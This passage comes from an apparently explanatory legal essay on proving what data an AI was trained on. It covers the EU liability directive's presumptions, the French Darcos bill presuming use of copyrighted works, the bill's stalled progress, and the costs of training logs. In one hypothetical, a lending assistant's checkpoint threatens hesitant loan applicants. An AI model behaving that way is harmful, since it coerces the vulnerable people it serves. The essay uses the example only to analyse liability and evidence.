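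The presumption for hard cases fills part of this gap. Complexity is only one example of an excessive difficulty, so a court could also count missing records as one. The lender could argue from the words "despite the disclosure of evidence" that the presumption applies only if some disclosure took place. But a lender that has handed over everything it has, however little, has complied with Article 9, and it would be strange if having less to disclose protected it from the presumption.

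The applicant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. In countries where civil courts expect near certainty, this meaningfully reduces what she has to prove. Where courts already require only that a claim be more likely true than not, it may help her very little.

The missing chats may matter less in her case than these rules suggest, because she has to prove that the assistant was unsafe, not how it became unsafe. Suppose an expert tests two versions of the assistant on 500 invented applicants who hesitate. The checkpoint from the night before her chat threatens 60 of them (12%), and the launch version threatens five (1%). That increase, together with her screenshots, would be good evidence of a defect. Whether the messages made her ill is mainly a medical question, and the training data wouldn't answer it.

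Losing the checkpoints would hurt her more, since nobody could then test the version she used. A court would have to decide from her screenshots and other applicants' complaints whether a defect was likely. The directive therefore gives developers some reason to keep old versions of a model, but much less reason to keep its training data.

### The French bill on copyrighted works

A copyright owner often has to prove what the developer used in training, which the Product Liability Directive lets a claimant leave unexplained. On December 12, 2025, the French senator Laure Darcos and colleagues from several parties introduced a bill to make such use easier to prove.

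The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) gives the wording that the Senate passed and an Assembly committee approved in June. In a civil dispute, the court would presume that an AI provider used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output makes that use plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence.

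The president of the Senate sent the original bill to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises parliament on draft laws. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), dated March 19, found no conflict with the constitution or EU law. EU countries may set their own rules of evidence, and the bill doesn't change what counts as infringement. On the Conseil's advice, the senators limited the bill to civil cases and replaced "exploited" with "used", because "exploited" in French law suggests a use that only the copyright owner can authorize.

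The bill would presume that a provider used a work, but not that the use was infringing. A provider that used a novel could still rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. For commercial developers, this exception requires lawful access to the work and doesn't apply if the owner has opted out. Whether it covers training generative models is still disputed.

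The law firm Dreyfus lists several ways to rebut the presumption of use, including proof that the work was not in the training data, that the provider had a license, or that an exception applied. Only the first disproves use. The others would show that the use was lawful, and a developer without records may have trouble proving any of them.

A single indication would be enough. According to the Conseil d'État, it could be the system's output, a technical expert's findings, a scientific article, a provider's public statement, or facts that emerged in another lawsuit, including one abroad. For example, a novelist in Paris could use an admission by OpenAI in the New York litigation.

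Maurel (2026), the Assembly member in charge of the bill, gives further examples in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*: proof that a developer used pirate libraries, long quotations that researchers extract from a model, and images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. Reproducing most of a novel is nearly conclusive. Use of a pirate library is strong evidence only for the books in it. A general resemblance in style is weak evidence that the developer used a particular drawing, and Dreyfus thinks that an isolated similarity may not be enough.

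The presumption could also affect companies that never collected any training data, such as one that builds an application on another company's model. At the Conseil d'État's suggestion, the bill covers both companies from the start. If a French novelist sued the lender because its assistant quoted her book, the lender could bring the maker of the underlying model into the case and ask it to bear the cost.

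### From a unanimous vote to a stalled bill

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on April 8, 2026. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), published in the French legal weekly *La Semaine Juridique*, welcomed the vote and argued that secrecy about training data deprives copyright owners of a remedy in court.

The bill has moved much more slowly in the National Assembly. The committee on cultural affairs approved it without changes, but the full Assembly ran out of time to debate it in June, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale*. The Socialist group then put it on the agenda for November 19, a day reserved for the group's own bills.

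By then, members had proposed 110 amendments to the bill's only article. *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reported that the digital industry had warned that some models could leave France, without naming any. The committee approved a compromise amendment on November 18 (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The next day, the far-right National Rally proposed a series of changes to slow the bill down, after similar efforts by the centrist group EPR (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos*). The Assembly again ran out of time before voting (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

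The European Parliament asked for something broader in a resolution it adopted on March 10, 2026, which Maurel quotes at length. The resolution, based on a report by the German member Axel Voss, calls for full transparency about the works that AI companies use. Under certain conditions, a company that did not provide this transparency would face a rebuttable presumption that it had used any relevant protected work, whether in training or when generating an answer.

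The two proposals differ mainly in what triggers the presumption. Under the French bill, a novelist would have to find an indication that a developer used her book, while under the Parliament's proposal, the developer's lack of transparency could be enough. A developer with no record of its training data would therefore be in a much weaker position under the Parliament's proposal. But the resolution isn't binding, and the European Commission would have to propose a law.

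### Whether developers would have to prove a negative

In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues that the French bill requires the impossible, because a developer can't show that a particular work played no part in a model with billions of parameters. He expects opportunistic lawsuits based on vague resemblances, but the passage about resemblances that he quotes from the bill is not in the text the committee approved in June.

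Tests of the weights can't show that a developer didn't train on a particular text. But the developer can prove this from a log it made during training, such as a sorted list of hashes. A filter of 50-character pieces is better because it also catches partial copies.

Maurel makes a similar point in response to AI companies, that other industries have to know where their materials come from. He expects the bill to encourage developers to document their sources and buy licenses before anyone sues.

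A log has limits as a defense. A translation or paraphrase of the novel would not match. A court would also want some proof that the log reflects the actual training. It would give little weight to a log that the developer produced after the lawsuit began.

The objection is strongest for models that already exist. The French bill would apply to cases already in court when it takes effect, including those about models trained years ago without a log. Developers can't create that log now, so they would have to rely on old crawl lists, filter settings and invoices, and might lose because they lack a record that no law required them to keep. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the presumption to models trained after a certain date, or by letting courts accept weaker evidence for older ones.

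Rudoni also asks why the presumption is necessary when a copyright owner can already ask a court to appoint an expert. It is necessary because the expert may find nothing to examine. If the developer kept no records, one side has to lose for lack of evidence. At present that is usually the copyright owner, who had no control over whether the records existed.

Two amendments from the Assembly show ways to narrow the presumption. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, proposed requiring several serious indications that point the same way, which would protect developers from claims based on style alone. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC9*, would have exempted any provider that met the AI Act's transparency duties, but the committee rejected this. The exemption would have been too generous, because a provider can meet those duties without telling a novelist whether it used her book. A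 better exemption would cover providers with a log that outsiders can check.

### Keeping the data, logging it, or presuming its use

A legislature that wanted to go beyond copyright could require developers to keep all their training data, require them to keep a log, or require neither but have courts presume against developers who kept neither. The table uses the earlier estimates of storage costs for 15 trillion tokens over ten years.

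| Rule | Cost to the developer | Effect on privacy | What a claimant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the data | About $144,000 for storage, plus security and legal risk | Severe if the data is personal | Can search the data and look for causes |
| Keep a log | About $1,150 for hashes, plus the cost of any checks | Small if outsiders can't guess the texts | Can find out whether the developer used a given text |
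| Presume use if there is no log | Nothing until someone sues | None directly | Can win without proof, given some indication of use |

A duty to keep everything would give the lending assistant's auditor the most evidence, including the chats from the hour when the disparity grew. Storage would cost almost nothing. But at 850 chats a day, the lender would hold about 3.1 million conversations about people's jobs and debts after ten years, and a single breach could expose them all. The duty would also force Google to collect typing that now stays on users' phones, and a developer that had used pirated books to keep them. A legislature could limit these problems by requiring developers to keep only a sample, and for a much shorter period.

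A duty to log would let the lender keep discarding its chats within the hour, and the applicant who refused to let it train on her chat could still find out whether it had done so anyway. The log would help explain the requests for extra documents only if the duty also covered facts such as failed uploads and rewards. Legislators would have to choose those facts in advance, and would probably miss some that later mattered.

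The French presumption wouldn't help her, since it covers copyrighted works and a chat about a loan is unlikely to be one. A similar rule for personal data could help. She might show that the lender's training log recorded more chats for the day she applied than the number of applicants who had agreed to have their chats used. The court would then presume that the lender had used her chat unless the lender proved otherwise. Without the log's count or a successful test with planted markers, she might have no indication to offer.

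A presumption also gives developers an uneven incentive to keep records. Suppose the lender faces a 20% chance of a $1 million claim by applicants who refused training. The claimants' chances of winning are invented:

| What the lender keeps | Claimants' chance, if it used their chats | Expected cost | Claimants' chance, if it didn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable log | 100% | $200,000 | 0% | $0 |
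| Nothing, under ordinary rules | 30% | $60,000 | 5% | $10,000 |
| Nothing, with a presumption | 90% | $180,000 | 60% | $120,000 |

Under ordinary rules, a lender that broke its promise saves $140,000 by keeping no log. The presumption cuts that saving to $20,000. It also gives an honest lender a strong reason to keep a log, because doing so now saves the lender $120,000 instead of $10,000.

But the presumption can't make keeping a truthful log in the interest of a lender that broke its promise, because the lender would certainly lose with the log and only probably lose without it. A fine for failing to keep a log could change that, but it would have to exceed $20,000 if regulators always noticed the missing log, or $40,000 if they noticed half the time. The lender might then be tempted to write a false log, so a legislature that imposed the fine would also have to pay for checks during training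 or make developers pay for them.
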